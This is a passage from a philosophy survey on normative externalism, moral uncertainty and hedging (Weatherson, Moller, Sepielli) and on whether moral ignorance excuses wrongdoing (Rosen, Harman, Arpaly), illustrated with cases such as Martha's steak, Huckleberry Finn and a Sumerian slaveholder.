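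The same argument applies to anything that can change gradually, including what a person ought to do. With the values used earlier for Jill's drugs, she ought to switch from the safe drug to B once the probability that B is the cure passes about 99.8 per cent. Suppose test results slowly raise this probability over an afternoon. Jill cannot tell exactly when it passes the threshold, so at some point she ought to give B but is not in a position to know it.

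Descartes and many later philosophers thought that we know our own minds in a way that we do not know the outside world. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, draws the general conclusion that if we have no such privilege, no norm can always guide us, and we can violate any norm blamelessly. This removes a common reason for tying duties to mental states. A woman who is only just cold can blamelessly break the rule "If you are cold, dance", much as the guest blamelessly takes the wrong jacket.

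Perspectivists might retreat further and say that duty depends on what seems to be the case rather than on what is the case. Bradley quotes a passage from Lasonen-Aarnio's *Guidance, epistemic filters, and non-accidental ought-doing* (2019) arguing that this does not help. Something can seem true to me even though I cannot distinguish my situation from a very similar one in which it does not seem true. If my duty depends on which situation I am in, I can do my duty only by accident. On this argument, perspectivism is itself a mild form of normative externalism in the broad sense, since it allows what a person ought to do to depend on facts she cannot access.

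### Whether some norm is always within reach

Bradley accepts Williamson's argument but thinks that Srinivasan and Lasonen-Aarnio draw too strong a conclusion from it. Some norm may always be usable even if no single norm always is, just as every mountain may have been climbed by someone without anyone having climbed them all. If I cannot tell whether something seems true to me, my duty must depend on something less specific that I can tell, such as that one of two things seems true.

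The Uber-norm, which combines all such norms, assigns a duty to each total body of evidence a person might know she has. But she may be unable to tell which part of the norm applies to her. Suppose she knows that she is cold but cannot tell whether she also knows that she is *very* cold. Bradley answers that she must know she is cold but need not know that this is the most she knows. In a thought experiment that illustrates how this could work, a man looking at a dial can say only that the pointer is between 52 and 54, but when he reaches for it his hand goes straight to 53. Bradley thinks the man knows more than he can say, and that such knowledge can guide him. Huckleberry Finn likewise does the right thing when he protects an escaped slave, though he believes he ought to turn the man in.

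These examples make the Uber-norm easier to follow, but they also weaken the complaint against objectivism, which began with people who could not tell what they ought to do. Huckleberry Finn cannot tell either. Suppose a reliable response to the relevant facts is enough for guidance. Then a fact about a patient's body might guide an experienced nurse who senses that the patient is about to collapse but cannot say how, since she might respond to that fact just as reliably. Bradley would reply that the nurse's evidence is guiding her, and that mental states have a privileged role because they are closely connected with the systems that control behaviour. But this connection comes in degrees, so the advantage it gives norms about mental states does too.

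The difference in degree is still large. If the probability that B is the cure is 99.81 per cent but Jill thinks it is just below the threshold, she will give the safe drug, worth 8, when the expected value of B is 0.9981 × 10 − 0.0019 × 1000 = 8.08. By the standard she is trying to meet, her mistake loses only 0.08 in expected value. The doctor with two pills does not face a borderline case. If the objective standard is the right one, she gets things as wrong as possible, and being more careful would not help her. An objectivist can fairly point out that perspectivism does not save her patient, but it does give her a standard that she can usually meet by thinking carefully.

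Perspectivists can also keep Lord's demand while giving up Prichard's. To give Sherman his pills because he needs them, Marcie has to know that he needs them. She does not have to know that she knows it, or that his need outweighs everything else. So a person may be able to know the reasons for a duty without being able to know that she has it. McHugh and Way say that perspectivists need not think that we can always find out what we ought to believe, and Way and Whiting call being unable to tell what you ought to do a "familiar, if frustrating, experience". This position is sensible, but perspectivists who take it can no longer object to objectivism merely because it gives people duties they cannot know about.

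### Knowing what you ought to do and deciding what to do

Williamson has since turned to ethics in *Good as Usual* (2025), where he defends a "realist, externalist, anti-sceptical" account of value and holds that we know many truths about value that do not depend on our minds. In *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) is willing to grant this, but denies that such knowledge settles what to do.

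Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. Another community has a word that works much like our "ought" but applies to different acts, and in their sense we "ought" to let the five die. A visitor who knows all the facts about both still has to decide whether to kill the one. Telling her that it is rational to do what she ought to do does not help, since the other community has its own word for "rational" too. Clarke-Doane concludes that only an intention can settle her question, and Risberg argued something similar about telling a lie to prevent suffering.

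If this is right, no fact about what we ought to do is usable in the fullest sense, even when we know it well. But this is equally true of facts about Jill's evidence and facts about her drugs, so it is no reason to prefer one kind to the other. The visitor's problem is also different from Jill's, because the visitor has two complete sets of answers and wonders which to live by, while Jill wants an answer to a single question.

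## Is moral risk like physical risk?

Clarke-Doane's visitor knows everything about what she ought to do and still has to decide what to do. More often, people have to decide while unsure whether an act is wrong. It is natural to treat the risk of doing wrong like the risk of hurting somebody, and Weatherson tests this comparison with examples of three women.

Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser. She reaches for an unmarked bottle that she is pretty sure contains sweetening syrup. But she remembers that she had arsenic in a similar bottle last week, and she is not certain she threw it out. Martha is choosing between steak, which she prefers, and tofu. She has studied the biology and the philosophy and concluded that eating meat is permissible, but she has doubts, as she would about any philosophical conclusion. Agnes is twelve weeks pregnant and wants an abortion. She has also studied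 the literature and is fairly sure, but not certain, that an abortion at this stage would be permissible.

Weatherson stipulates that all three women are right about what they are unsure of, so that if any of them acts wrongly, only the risk can explain why. He is not taking a side on meat or abortion.

Carla plainly should not use the syrup. According to the symmetry argument, Martha and Agnes would be taking the same kind of risk, so they should also choose the safe option. Russell reports that Weatherson considers this the best argument for internalism about moral principles. Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* lists three reasons why philosophers think a person's doubts about ordinary facts affect what she ought to do. This view explains what is wrong with recklessness, gives her guidance she can use, and fits our practice of blaming people in light of what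 they knew. Each reason seems to apply to moral doubts as well.

The argument does not count against Moore, who ignored both kinds of doubt and so treated them alike. It is a challenge to philosophers like Weatherson, who think Carla would act very wrongly by using the syrup, even though it is harmless.

### A divided committee

Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, supports the argument with a case about Frank, the dean of a large medical school. Frank can pursue some important research in two ways, and the only difference he can see is that plan A involves slightly less paperwork. He consults his ethics committee. All ten members are convinced plan B is permissible, but four believe plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank trusts the members and has no time to investigate for himself. If he chooses plan A to save some paperwork, he does not seem to take the risk of wrongdoing seriously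 enough, even though most of the committee thinks both plans are permissible.

For Moller, a moral risk is a reason against an act, but we need not avoid every such risk. A duty to do so would require people to ruin their lives to avoid a remote chance of some trivial wrong, and would leave them with no permissible option whenever all their options were risky. The strength of the reason depends on how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it might be, how much the agent would lose by not doing it, whether she is responsible for having to choose, and whether the alternative is risky too. The verdicts on Martha and Agnes may therefore differ. Martha would give up only a nicer dinner and Agnes far more, though the wrong Agnes fears may also be graver. Weatherson and Moller agree that legislators cannot avoid moral risk simply by banning what might be wrong, since a ban on something permissible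 would itself wrong people.

Weatherson replies that a dean has a duty to respect his school's procedures, so ignoring the committee is bad practice whatever we think about moral risk. Also, four sensible people would not call a plan a catastrophe for no reason. If they know something about its effects that Frank doesn't, he is running an ordinary risk, like Carla. Otherwise they must accept a moral theory that he doesn't. To isolate this second possibility, Weatherson supposes that Frank and the committee agree about what each plan will do, who could complain about it, and so on. They even agree that plan A violates Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that you should act only on maxims you could will everyone to act on. The four objectors are Kantians who think they can answer the latest criticisms of Kant. Weatherson thinks this should not matter to Frank at all.

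This version does make the objection look academic. But a reader who is confident that the Kantians are wrong can dismiss it more easily than Frank can, if he really thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that they are right.

Moller's other example also involves no hidden facts. Because of a temporary condition, any child Sally conceives now will be severely disabled, though its life will be worth living. If she waits a month, she will conceive a healthy child. She thinks it slightly more likely than not that conceiving now is permissible, since the disabled child would otherwise never exist and so could not complain. But she recognises that if conceiving now is wrong, it is probably deeply wrong, and that waiting would be only a little inconvenient. Moller thinks we can criticise her for going ahead even if conceiving now is permissible. He points out that readers who already believe it is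 wrong may find it hard to tell whether they are reacting to the risk. Even so, it is hard to see how someone who cared about avoiding serious wrongs could refuse to wait a month.

### The missing premise

Weatherson sets out the argument about Martha with a gap in it:

1. Eating steak might be wrong.
2. Eating tofu is definitely permissible.
3. (Missing premise)
4. Therefore, Martha should not eat steak.

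The simplest principle that would fill the gap is that if one option might be wrong and another is definitely permissible, it is wrong to choose the first. As we saw with the rigorists, anyone who accepts this principle cannot remain unsure whether eating meat is wrong. The same problem arises if we replace "wrong" throughout with any other term of criticism.

Using two different terms avoids the problem, as in the principle that choosing what might be wrong is *irrational*. Lockhart defended something like this principle. Weatherson thinks it implausible that Martha would be irrational but in no way immoral. Moller objects that if someone has strong personal reasons for an act that is unlikely to be wrong, she can reply that she has most reason, all things considered, to do it.

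Weatherson declines to examine further principles one by one, because refuting one would only prompt another. He suspects that they all get their appeal from the first principle and from the comparison with Carla. That may be unfair to Moller, who needs only the claim that we have *some* reason to avoid what might be wrong. Martha can accept this claim and still be as unsure about meat as before. So Weatherson's case depends mainly on showing that the comparison with Carla is bad.

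### Skipping the gallery

Weatherson compares this with choices about a person's own welfare. Ricky is baking a cake for himself and finds the same unmarked bottle that Carla did. Using it would be irrational. Bob is deciding whether to stop at an art gallery on his way home. His colleague, inspired by Moore, thinks that welfare consists only of appreciating beauty and loving other people. Bob is almost sure, correctly, that the colleague is wrong. He can recognise beautiful paintings, but they don't move him, and he has already learned what he can from them. Visiting the gallery would make his walk only slightly longer, but he goes straight home. Weatherson thinks that this is perfectly rational.

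| | Unsure about an ordinary fact | Unsure about what matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk to one's own welfare** | Ricky | Bob |
| **Risk of acting immorally** | Carla | Martha and Agnes |

Weatherson distinguishes two readings of the principle that it is irrational to risk your welfare for nothing. On the first, it is irrational for Bob to take pointless risks with the things that in fact make up his welfare, which in this example are health, happiness and friendship. On the second, it is irrational for him to take pointless risks with his welfare, *whatever that turns out to be*. Weatherson accepts only the first, which allows Bob to skip the gallery because doing so endangers none of those things. Ricky would violate it, because arsenic would kill him. Similarly, Carla would endanger people, who do matter, whereas Martha would only risk violating a principle that is in fact false.

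The verdict about Bob is plausible, but partly because so little depends on one visit. Moller mentions a more serious case, an old man who looks back and wishes he had spent more time with his family and less on making a fortune. Suppose as a young man he suspected he was overrating money, and could have spent his evenings at home with almost no harm to his career. It would have been sensible to do so. Weatherson could say that the man should have gone home because his family mattered, not because he suspected that it did. But if we did not know whether family or money mattered more, we would still advise him to go home.

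### Wanting to do what is right

Weatherson thinks Bob would need a strange motive to visit the gallery. He would be going only because the visit might increase his welfare, not for pleasure or to learn anything. Martha, too, would need a strange motive to refuse the steak. She does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and the example assumes she doesn't have to. She could refuse only because she wanted to avoid doing wrong, whatever that turned out to be.

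Philosophers distinguish two ways of wanting to do the right thing. In *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, Hicks illustrates them with two people, assuming that both have a duty to give their spare money to charity. Alicia wants to give hers away and rarely thinks about duty. She desires the right act *de re*, because what she wants to do is in fact right. Albert wants to do his duty but doesn't know whether it includes giving, and he would prefer to keep the money. He desires the right act *de dicto*, under the description "whatever is right".

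Michael Smith used this distinction in *The Moral Problem* (1994), in the dispute about whether moral judgments necessarily motivate. When a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motives usually change too. Philosophers who deny that the new judgment itself motivates her might explain this by a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith objected that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their children and friends, and that caring only about doing what one believes to be right, in the *de dicto* sense, is "a fetish or moral vice". Weatherson applies this charge of fetishism to hedging, which is choosing an option because it is morally safer. He says that a good person who dives into a river to save a child does so because the child needs rescuing, not because it is the right thing to do.

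Weatherson admits that acts of conscience are a problem for his view. People sometimes make great sacrifices and say they did so because it was the right thing to do, and we admire them for it. He has to say that they were really moved by some feature that made the act right, even if they could not say what it was.

### Whether hedging needs this motive

Sepielli answers in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* that Martha might refuse the steak out of concern for the cow. If she thinks the cow's suffering might matter, she can care about it somewhat, though less than if she were sure. A medical review board that does not know how to weigh patients' autonomy against their welfare can likewise care about both. Sepielli adds that Michael Smith himself later held that moral judgments motivate us more strongly the more confident we are and the more important we think the matter is, and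 that Smith saw nothing especially fetishistic about uncertain judgments.

If we asked Martha why she ordered tofu, she would probably say, "If the cow's interests turn out to matter, eating it would be very wrong." This sounds like concern about wrongness, but according to Sepielli, she mentions her uncertainty because citing only the cow's interests would suggest that she was sure they mattered.

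Sepielli needs only the claim that Martha *can* care about cows because she doubts whether they matter. An example that Weatherson adapts from Lara Buchak is consistent with that claim. Annie learns something that makes her slightly more confident that her brother Jack did something horrible. If he did it, she would not value their relationship, but she goes on valuing it exactly as much as before. A small change in what we think might be valuable need not change what we value. So Martha can doubt whether cows matter without caring about them at all, but this doesn't show that her doubt can't lead her to care.

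Martha may also be moved by something more specific than wrongness. Weatherson allows that a person can refuse to do something because it might be cowardly, or might be free-riding, without any fetishism. But he thinks such reasons are often weak. Letting somebody else kill your dinner may be a little cowardly, for example, but that is not a decisive reason to avoid meat. Sepielli replies that cowardice is a conveniently weak example. When he first came to think that moral uncertainty mattered, he was worried about doing something tantamount to murder, and that kind of reason is not easily outweighed.

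### Whether it is a bad motive

Even if hedging does require concern for rightness as such, Sepielli points out that Michael Smith criticised people who care only about rightness. Martha could care directly about animals, friends and fairness when she knew what they required, and fall back on a concern for rightness when she did not. Weatherson answers that if rightness is only one of her concerns, the others may outweigh it, so we cannot conclude that she should refuse the steak. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks moral risk always settles the matter, but Moller does not hold that view.

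Hicks interprets the objection as one about moral worth, the credit a person deserves for doing the right thing for the right reasons. On this interpretation, a hedger might be apathetic, ignoring the features that make her act right, or she might be a zealot, moved by the mere label "right". Hicks accepts this account of moral worth and argues that hedgers can avoid both failings.

The argument treats moral uncertainty as an obstacle, because it makes it hard to do the right thing except by luck. If a corrupt politician is blocking just laws, you have a reason to vote him out or, if you can't, to work for just laws in some other way. Similarly, Martha has a reason to resolve her uncertainty if she can. If she can't, she has a reason to look for the next best way of acting permissibly, which will sometimes be hedging. A person who hedges for this reason is responding to a genuine moral reason,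 so she is neither apathetic nor a zealot. Hicks even suggests that refusing to hedge can be a form of apathy.

Weatherson would probably reject the starting point. Martha's uncertainty is an obstacle only if she aims to act permissibly as such, and he denies that she should have this aim. Hicks compares an uncertain person to somebody who doesn't know where the grocery store is and could reach it only by accident. Martha is more like somebody who has studied the map and is nearly sure of the way. If she eats the steak because she has concluded that it is permissible, it is not just luck that she acts permissibly.

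Two examples support Hicks better. Anthony is wondering whether to set his cat on fire for fun, and says that he "just wants to do the right thing". Fatima, a teacher, says the same about whether to fail a student for plagiarism, which would be fair but might not be in the student's interest. Anthony is horrifying in a way that Fatima is not, which Hicks explains by saying that Anthony places no limits on what might count as right, while Fatima knows some clear cases of right and wrong.

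Weatherson could say instead that Fatima is moved by fairness and by concern for her student, and is trying to reconcile the two. That is plausible, but then we can say something similar about Martha, that she is moved by the cow's interests. So either a concern for rightness as such can be admirable, or people who are unsure what is right need not be motivated by that concern.

Sepielli's remaining, more basic objection is that even if everyone who hedged did so from a bad motive, it would not follow that they ought not to hedge. Kant's shopkeeper ought to charge fair prices even though he does it for profit. It would also be odd for Martha to reason, "If I ordered tofu, my motive would be bad, so I'll have the steak." That would show more concern for her own moral purity than hedging does. And she may have no better motive available, because ignoring her doubts and acting on faith would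 be reckless by her own standards. Weatherson could treat the bad motive merely as evidence that she has no duty to hedge, but, as Sepielli says, that would not explain why she has no such duty.

### Whether the cases differ at all

Field grants that Martha may eat the steak but denies that this shows a difference between moral and factual doubt, because people may take small risks of both kinds. Amber wants to drive to an art gallery, though she knows there is a slight chance she will hurt someone on the way. Most of us think she may go, and the harm she risks is far worse than any wrong involved in one steak dinner. Field gives the steak a pleasure value of 20, the tofu 5, and the possible wrong a moral value of −10. Simply adding these figures would be a mistake, since it would favor steak by 10 to 5 even for a woman who was certain that eating it was wrong. But the comparison with Amber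 does not depend on them.

Field then varies Martha's case. If Martha is choosing whether to eat meat for the rest of her life, her doubts seem to matter more. Louise thinks that eating meat is probably permissible but suspects herself of wishful thinking. Nora, a philosophy student, is as confident as Martha but has not bothered to read any of the arguments. Both seem more reckless than Martha, although all three order steak and eating it is, by stipulation, permissible. Weatherson can say that Louise and Nora are worse at thinking about ethics, but he has to deny that this makes it any more wrong for them to order steak.

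Jill's choice between three drugs also has moral versions. Tanishka, a doctor, has a patient who feels that his healthy left leg is not his own and wants her to remove it. If autonomy matters more than avoiding harm, amputating would be very good and refusing very bad. If avoiding harm matters more, the reverse is true. Field thinks that she should instead refer him for therapy, which would probably relieve some of his symptoms. Russell describes a similar case from Weatherson's book, in which a woman could help a friend to obtain an abortion in mid- to late pregnancy, report her to the authorities, or do neither. Weatherson thinks that the woman should not play it safe by doing neither, but should help her friend or report her, depending on which is really right, even if she cannot tell.

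One worry about caution is that it would prevent moral progress. Rosa Parks defied segregation when many people around her accepted it, and if their disagreement should have made her less certain, perhaps she was reckless. Field replies that disagreement from biased neighbours who have not considered the same evidence gives nobody much reason for doubt. Parks had good grounds for her view, unlike a man who picks up racist opinions on internet forums and also thinks he is standing up for what is right. Moller's list of factors suggests a further reply, which is that going along with segregation was morally risky too, so caution would not have favoured it.

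Harman's comparison between the police officer and the father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive is harder for Field, because the same 10 per cent doubt seems to require only the officer to hold back. Field can answer that the quality of the evidence matters as well as the degree of confidence. The officer has a reasonable fear that someone is behind the targets, whereas a speaker's opinion about women drivers should not have given the father a 10 per cent doubt. To compare the two kinds of risk fairly, we need a moral doubt that is reasonable, concerns something grave, and requires little sacrifice to allow for. Sally's doubt about conceiving now meets these conditions, and the cautious choice does seem right in her case.

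### Doubts that are partly factual

Many people who worry about eating meat are sure that causing serious suffering for a trivial pleasure is wrong, but do not know how much some animals can suffer. Their uncertainty is about the facts rather than about morality, so they are in Carla's position, and Weatherson's reply does not apply to them.

Someone might believe that killing is wrong because it destroys a soul, and think that cows or foetuses may have souls. Weatherson concedes that if she eats meat or has an abortion anyway, she acts immorally because of the risk. He adds that he has no good evidence about how often people's doubts about meat and abortion are of this kind, how often they concern virtues and vices, and how often they concern only right and wrong. So his argument may not apply to many actual appeals to moral caution.

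The concession may extend to Moller's own argument. One of Moller's main examples of an issue we could easily get wrong is whether a foetus is the same individual as the child who may later exist. The answer depends on whether we are fundamentally living organisms or psychological beings, which is a metaphysical question, like the one about souls. If Weatherson counts doubts about souls as factual, it is unclear why he should not also count doubts about personal identity as factual.

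Some people cannot tell whether their doubt is factual or moral. Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, discusses a case from William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person, but does not know whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether this is because she is unsure what chickens can experience or what it takes to be a person. If only factual doubts count, she seems unable to work out whether hers counts.

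An externalist can reasonably answer that what Sophie should do depends on how likely she thinks it is that chickens fit the true account of what makes something a person. If the ability to feel certain things is enough, and she thinks chickens may well have it, she should not eat them. If persons must also be able to plan their lives, and she is sure that chickens cannot, she may eat them. Sophie cannot tell which verdict applies to her, but externalists already accept that people cannot always tell what they ought to do.

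Externalists face a harder case when a factual doubt depends on a moral one. Podgorski imagines that an angel who knows what is good, and never lies, gives Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She knows that opening it will release one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She divides her confidence equally between two theories of value. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, these values are reversed. Theory A is true. Since the angel has told her the result will be good, Heloise infers that the box contains an azzip if Theory A is true and a buzzip if Theory B is. She is therefore 50 per cent confident that it contains an azzip and 50 per cent confident that it contains a buzzip.

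Obviously she should open the box. But Weatherson's approach seems to require combining her factual beliefs with the true values, which makes the expected value of opening it ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5. Leaving it closed is worth 0, so on this calculation she should leave it closed. If a truthful devil had brought the box and promised something very bad, her beliefs about what was inside would be the same, and so would the result. Podgorski concludes that we cannot get both cases right without taking account of Heloise's moral uncertainty.

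Robinson replies that the calculation leaves out what the angel said. Suppose a friend who nearly always gives you things you like offers you a pie from a bakery that also sells prank pies filled with exploding ink. You cannot tell from the pie's name which kind it is, but you can trust your friend and eat it. Similarly, Heloise can trust the angel and ignore both the creatures and the theories.

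This is good advice, but the two cases differ slightly. Your friend's offer is evidence about what is in the pie, which is an ordinary fact. The angel tells Heloise only that whatever is in the box is good, which is a moral fact, and this doesn't make her any more confident that the box contains an azzip. Robinson recognises the difficulty, and thinks externalists can avoid it if they stop defining moral uncertainty as just uncertainty about moral facts and explain more carefully what it means for a doubt to be relevant. Harman might instead accept that Heloise should leave the box closed, having already said that Arthur should not press the green button even though a truthful oracle told him it was his duty.

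## Does ignorance of morality excuse?

According to Harman, Arthur does wrong if he presses the green button, even though a truthful oracle has told him that pressing it is his duty. This would be easier to accept if Arthur were not to blame. Objectivists say that Chen, who had no way of knowing that her light switch would set off a bomb, did wrong but is not to blame. But Chen was ignorant of an ordinary fact. To excuse people who do wrong because they accept false moral principles, externalists would have to say that ignorance of morality excuses too. Harman denies this, and Weatherson thinks such ignorance is a limited excuse at most.

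### Tracing blame back

Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, starts with ignorance of fact. Ed is walking through the woods and strays onto private land. He has no right to be there, but whether he is to blame for trespassing depends on whether he is to blame for not knowing that. If he carelessly walked past the signs, he is to blame. If he looked out for signs and missed them, he is not to blame, although he could have checked the boundaries at the municipal office before setting out. He would not be to blame even if somebody had slipped a map into his backpack, because he had no reason to look for one. His blame depends on what he had a duty to find out, which can be much less than what he could have found out.

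Zimmerman and Rosen developed this thought into an argument that people are to blame for far less than we suppose. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, sets out Rosen's version, which has three main premises:

1. If a person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame, that is only because she is to blame for the ignorance.
2. She is to blame for the ignorance only if it results from some earlier act or omission for which she is to blame.
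3. Whenever a person does wrong, she either acts out of ignorance or knows that she has most reason to do something else.

Rosen defends premise 2 by saying that we do not choose our beliefs, so we can be to blame for them only through things we did or failed to do, such as asking questions and taking notes. His example is a surgeon who orders type A blood for a patient with type B because she forgot to double-check the chart and does not know the patient's type. Her forgetting was also a kind of ignorance, so to decide whether she is to blame for it, we have to look further back. Perhaps she is often forgetful and should have asked a colleague to remind her. If that never occurred to her either, we have to look back further still. She is to blame only if we eventually reach something she did while fully aware that she should not do it. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia, and most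 mistakes probably do not begin with it.

Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, extends the principle from factual to moral ignorance, and tentatively to ignorance of what one has most reason to do. This excuses many more people. A fanatic who thinks murder is his duty is not to blame unless he came to think so by doing something he knew he shouldn't. The same is true of someone who knows an act is wrong but sincerely believes her own convenience matters more. People are directly to blame only when they act against their own judgment about what they should do. This has the strange result that a gangster who kills with a troubled conscience may be to blame when one who kills wholeheartedly is not.

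Zimmerman has since defended a similar conclusion at length in *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility* (2022). In a review with the same title, Robichaud (2025) says that philosophers long neglected the question of when ignorance excuses, and counts Zimmerman among the most prominent of those working on it. Robichaud's own view is less extreme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), he thinks a person can be to blame if she believed she had good enough reason to act otherwise, even if she did not think the reason decisive.

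Several objections stop the regress earlier. Harman adapts one from Alexander Guerrero. Alice spoons a white powder into Bob's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. It is cyanide. Alice didn't know that, but she is to blame for what she did even if she is not to blame for her uncertainty. So mere ignorance does not excuse, though false belief might. The same seems to apply to someone who does wrong while unsure whether her act is wrong. It also applies to forgetfulness, since a doctor who forgets to check a chart does not falsely believe that she needn't check it.

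Premise 2 is also doubtful. Michele Moody-Adams points out that people who profit from a practice may not want to see what is wrong with it, and may avoid thinking about it without realising it. William FitzPatrick describes a businessman, Mr. Potter, who thinks his ruthless methods are merely aggressive because he is too arrogant or lazy to consider other views. FitzPatrick thinks this makes him culpable. Neil Levy replies that we cannot reasonably expect Potter to correct faults he does not recognise as faults. But arrogant people seldom think they are arrogant, and we still blame them for their arrogance.

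These objections do not apply to someone who has thought hard about morality, does not want to avoid the truth, and still sincerely believes something terrible. Harman thinks there are many such people, and that they are still to blame.

### What a false moral belief can show

In Harman (2019), *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, Anne gives her sick husband what she has every reason to think is the cure, and it poisons him. Everyone agrees that she is blameless. This might be because she did not know she was poisoning him, or because she did not know she was doing wrong. If the second explanation is correct, moral ignorance should excuse too. But the first is enough to explain why she is blameless, so the case gives us no reason to accept the second. Rosen therefore cannot simply generalise from ordinary mistakes, though he may still be right. Anne lacks both kinds of knowledge, so we need to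 consider people who lack only one.

Harman's own account develops Nomy Arpaly's idea that an act is blameworthy if and only if it results from caring too little about what is morally significant. This caring is *de re*, meaning that it is about things like other people's lives rather than about doing right as such. Anne cares about her husband's life, and nothing she does suggests otherwise. A Mafia member who kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money knows that he is killing an innocent man for profit. He may sincerely think it his duty, but Harman holds that this belief is itself a way of caring too little about the shopkeeper's life. He is to blame for both the belief and the killing, but neither is blameworthy because the other is. Harman therefore rejects premises 1 and 2, but agrees with Rosen that the man could not be to blame for the killing if he were blameless for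 the belief.

Harman argues that people who know they are doing wrong are not always more to blame than people who do not. In one case, Kurt and Louis both help to keep same-sex marriage illegal in the state where Mark lives with his partner. Kurt is an intellectual who believes that homosexuality is wrong. Louis thinks that Mark should be able to marry, but campaigns against same-sex marriage because somebody pays him to. Mark can resent both men for knowingly working to deny him his rights. He can also resent Kurt for thinking Mark's relationship is worth less than other people's, and Harman concludes that Kurt is more to blame.

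The comparison does show that a sincere belief can be insulting. But Mark can also complain that Louis, unlike Kurt, understood exactly what he was taking from Mark and sold it. It is hard to say which complaint is more serious. We can accept that Kurt's sincerity does not excuse him without agreeing that he is worse than Louis.

Harman's account is less convincing when a person cares about all the right things but weighs them badly. Rosen imagines that Truman was wrong to order the bombing of Hiroshima, but did so only after considering the arguments on both sides as scrupulously as anyone could ask. Two people can care equally about the lives at stake and disagree about whether one may kill some to save others. Even if one of them must be wrong, his mistake need not show a lack of concern for the people killed. Harman could say that such a belief is not blameworthy, but then a purely moral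 mistake could excuse.

Harman (2017), in *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?*, raises a related puzzle. The principle that explains why certain morally ignorant people are to blame does not explain why some other people, who also know the facts that make their acts wrong, are blameless. Suppose a nurse knows a patient's weight, the safe dose per kilogram and the strength of a tablet, but makes an innocent arithmetic slip and gives too much. In a sense she knew everything that made the dose dangerous, but we excuse her because she did not put the facts together. Rosen can ask why we should not sometimes excuse people who fail to put moral considerations together.

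### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn has an easy opportunity to turn in Jim, the escaped slave he is travelling with, but finds that he can't. He still thinks he ought to, and decides he will just have to be bad. Weatherson mentions the case as a possible argument for externalism, because it seems that only internalists have to find something bad in what Huck does.

Arpaly thinks that Huck also deserves praise. Although he could not say so, he is moved by Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping Jim right. Paulina Sliwa disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that we praise people for doing the right thing intentionally, and that Huck cannot do this without knowing what the right thing is. Zimmerman goes further and holds that Huck is to blame, because he acts while believing that his act is wrong.

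We can test these views by changing Huck's motive. Suppose he protects Jim only because he enjoys having company on the raft, and would protect a murderer for the same reason. This Huck deserves much less credit than Arpaly's, though both help Jim intentionally and neither knows that he is doing right. The difference must lie in what they care about, which supports Arpaly against Sliwa. The comparison also makes Zimmerman's verdict look harsh, since he condemns both versions of Huck for defying a principle that no decent person would follow.

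Harman praises Huck for helping Jim but blames him for believing that he shouldn't. If Huck fully appreciated Jim's humanity, he would not think that Jim ought to be a slave. These judgments are consistent, because a person can have conflicting attitudes, but the blame seems harsh on a boy who learned the belief from everyone who brought him up.

Russell considers a version of Huck who turns Jim in after weighing, as well as he can, what his family, friends and teachers have told him against what he has learned from knowing Jim. Russell thinks that this Huck acts wrongly but is blameless. Arpaly's idea suggests that he is blameworthy, because if Huck deserves credit for being moved by Jim's humanity when he helps him, then failing to be moved by it should count against him.

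### The slaveholder and the slave

Rosen's main example of blameless moral ignorance is a lord in ancient Sumer. He buys and sells people who have defaulted on their debts or lost a battle, forces them to work, and separates families when it suits him. Everybody knows being a slave is terrible, but nobody suggests owning one is wrong. The lord does not believe his slaves are naturally inferior, and accepts that he might have become a slave himself if a battle had gone badly. So he need not be mistaken about any non-moral fact.

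Rosen has no doubt that the lord acts wrongly. But the lord may be as thoughtful and conscientious as anyone could expect, and it would have taken a moral genius to see that a universally accepted practice was unjust. Rosen concludes that we should regret what the lord did without being angry with him. Rosen thinks we should react the same way if we discovered a traditional slaveholding society today, which suggests that the reason is not merely that we find it hard to be angry with people who lived so long ago.

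Weatherson and Russell reply that the cruelty of slavery was visible to the people who practised it. Russell suggests that they were negligent, and so were not doing the best they could. The charge of negligence fits some slaveholders better than others. Rosen's lord knows very well how bad it is to be a slave, but he doesn't see that this gives him a reason to free anyone. Looking harder at the suffering might not have changed his mind.

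Harman thinks the lord is blameworthy simply because he knows he is enslaving people. Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, also thinks that an act can express contempt for other people's interests even if the ignorance behind it is nobody's fault. Albuquerque (2024), in *Recklessness and Responsibility*, starts instead from the idea that people are to blame only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong, and argues that this requires them to be aware of the risk they impose but does not require them to believe it is unjustified. The lord meets this condition because he knows what he is doing to his slaves, though Rosen would doubt that he had a fair opportunity to see what was wrong with it.

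Rosen asks how we should feel about the lord, but we can also ask how his slaves should feel. When a careful driver injures someone through no fault of his own, Rosen thinks the victim is morally obliged to forgive him. He thinks daughters are likewise obliged to forgive a 1950s father like Hannibal, who saved only for his sons. It seems to follow that a woman whose children the lord has sold must forgive him too, once she understands how he came to think as he does. This is very hard to believe. The driver did not mean to hurt anyone, whereas the lord knew what he was doing to her and thought her grief did not matter enough to stop him.

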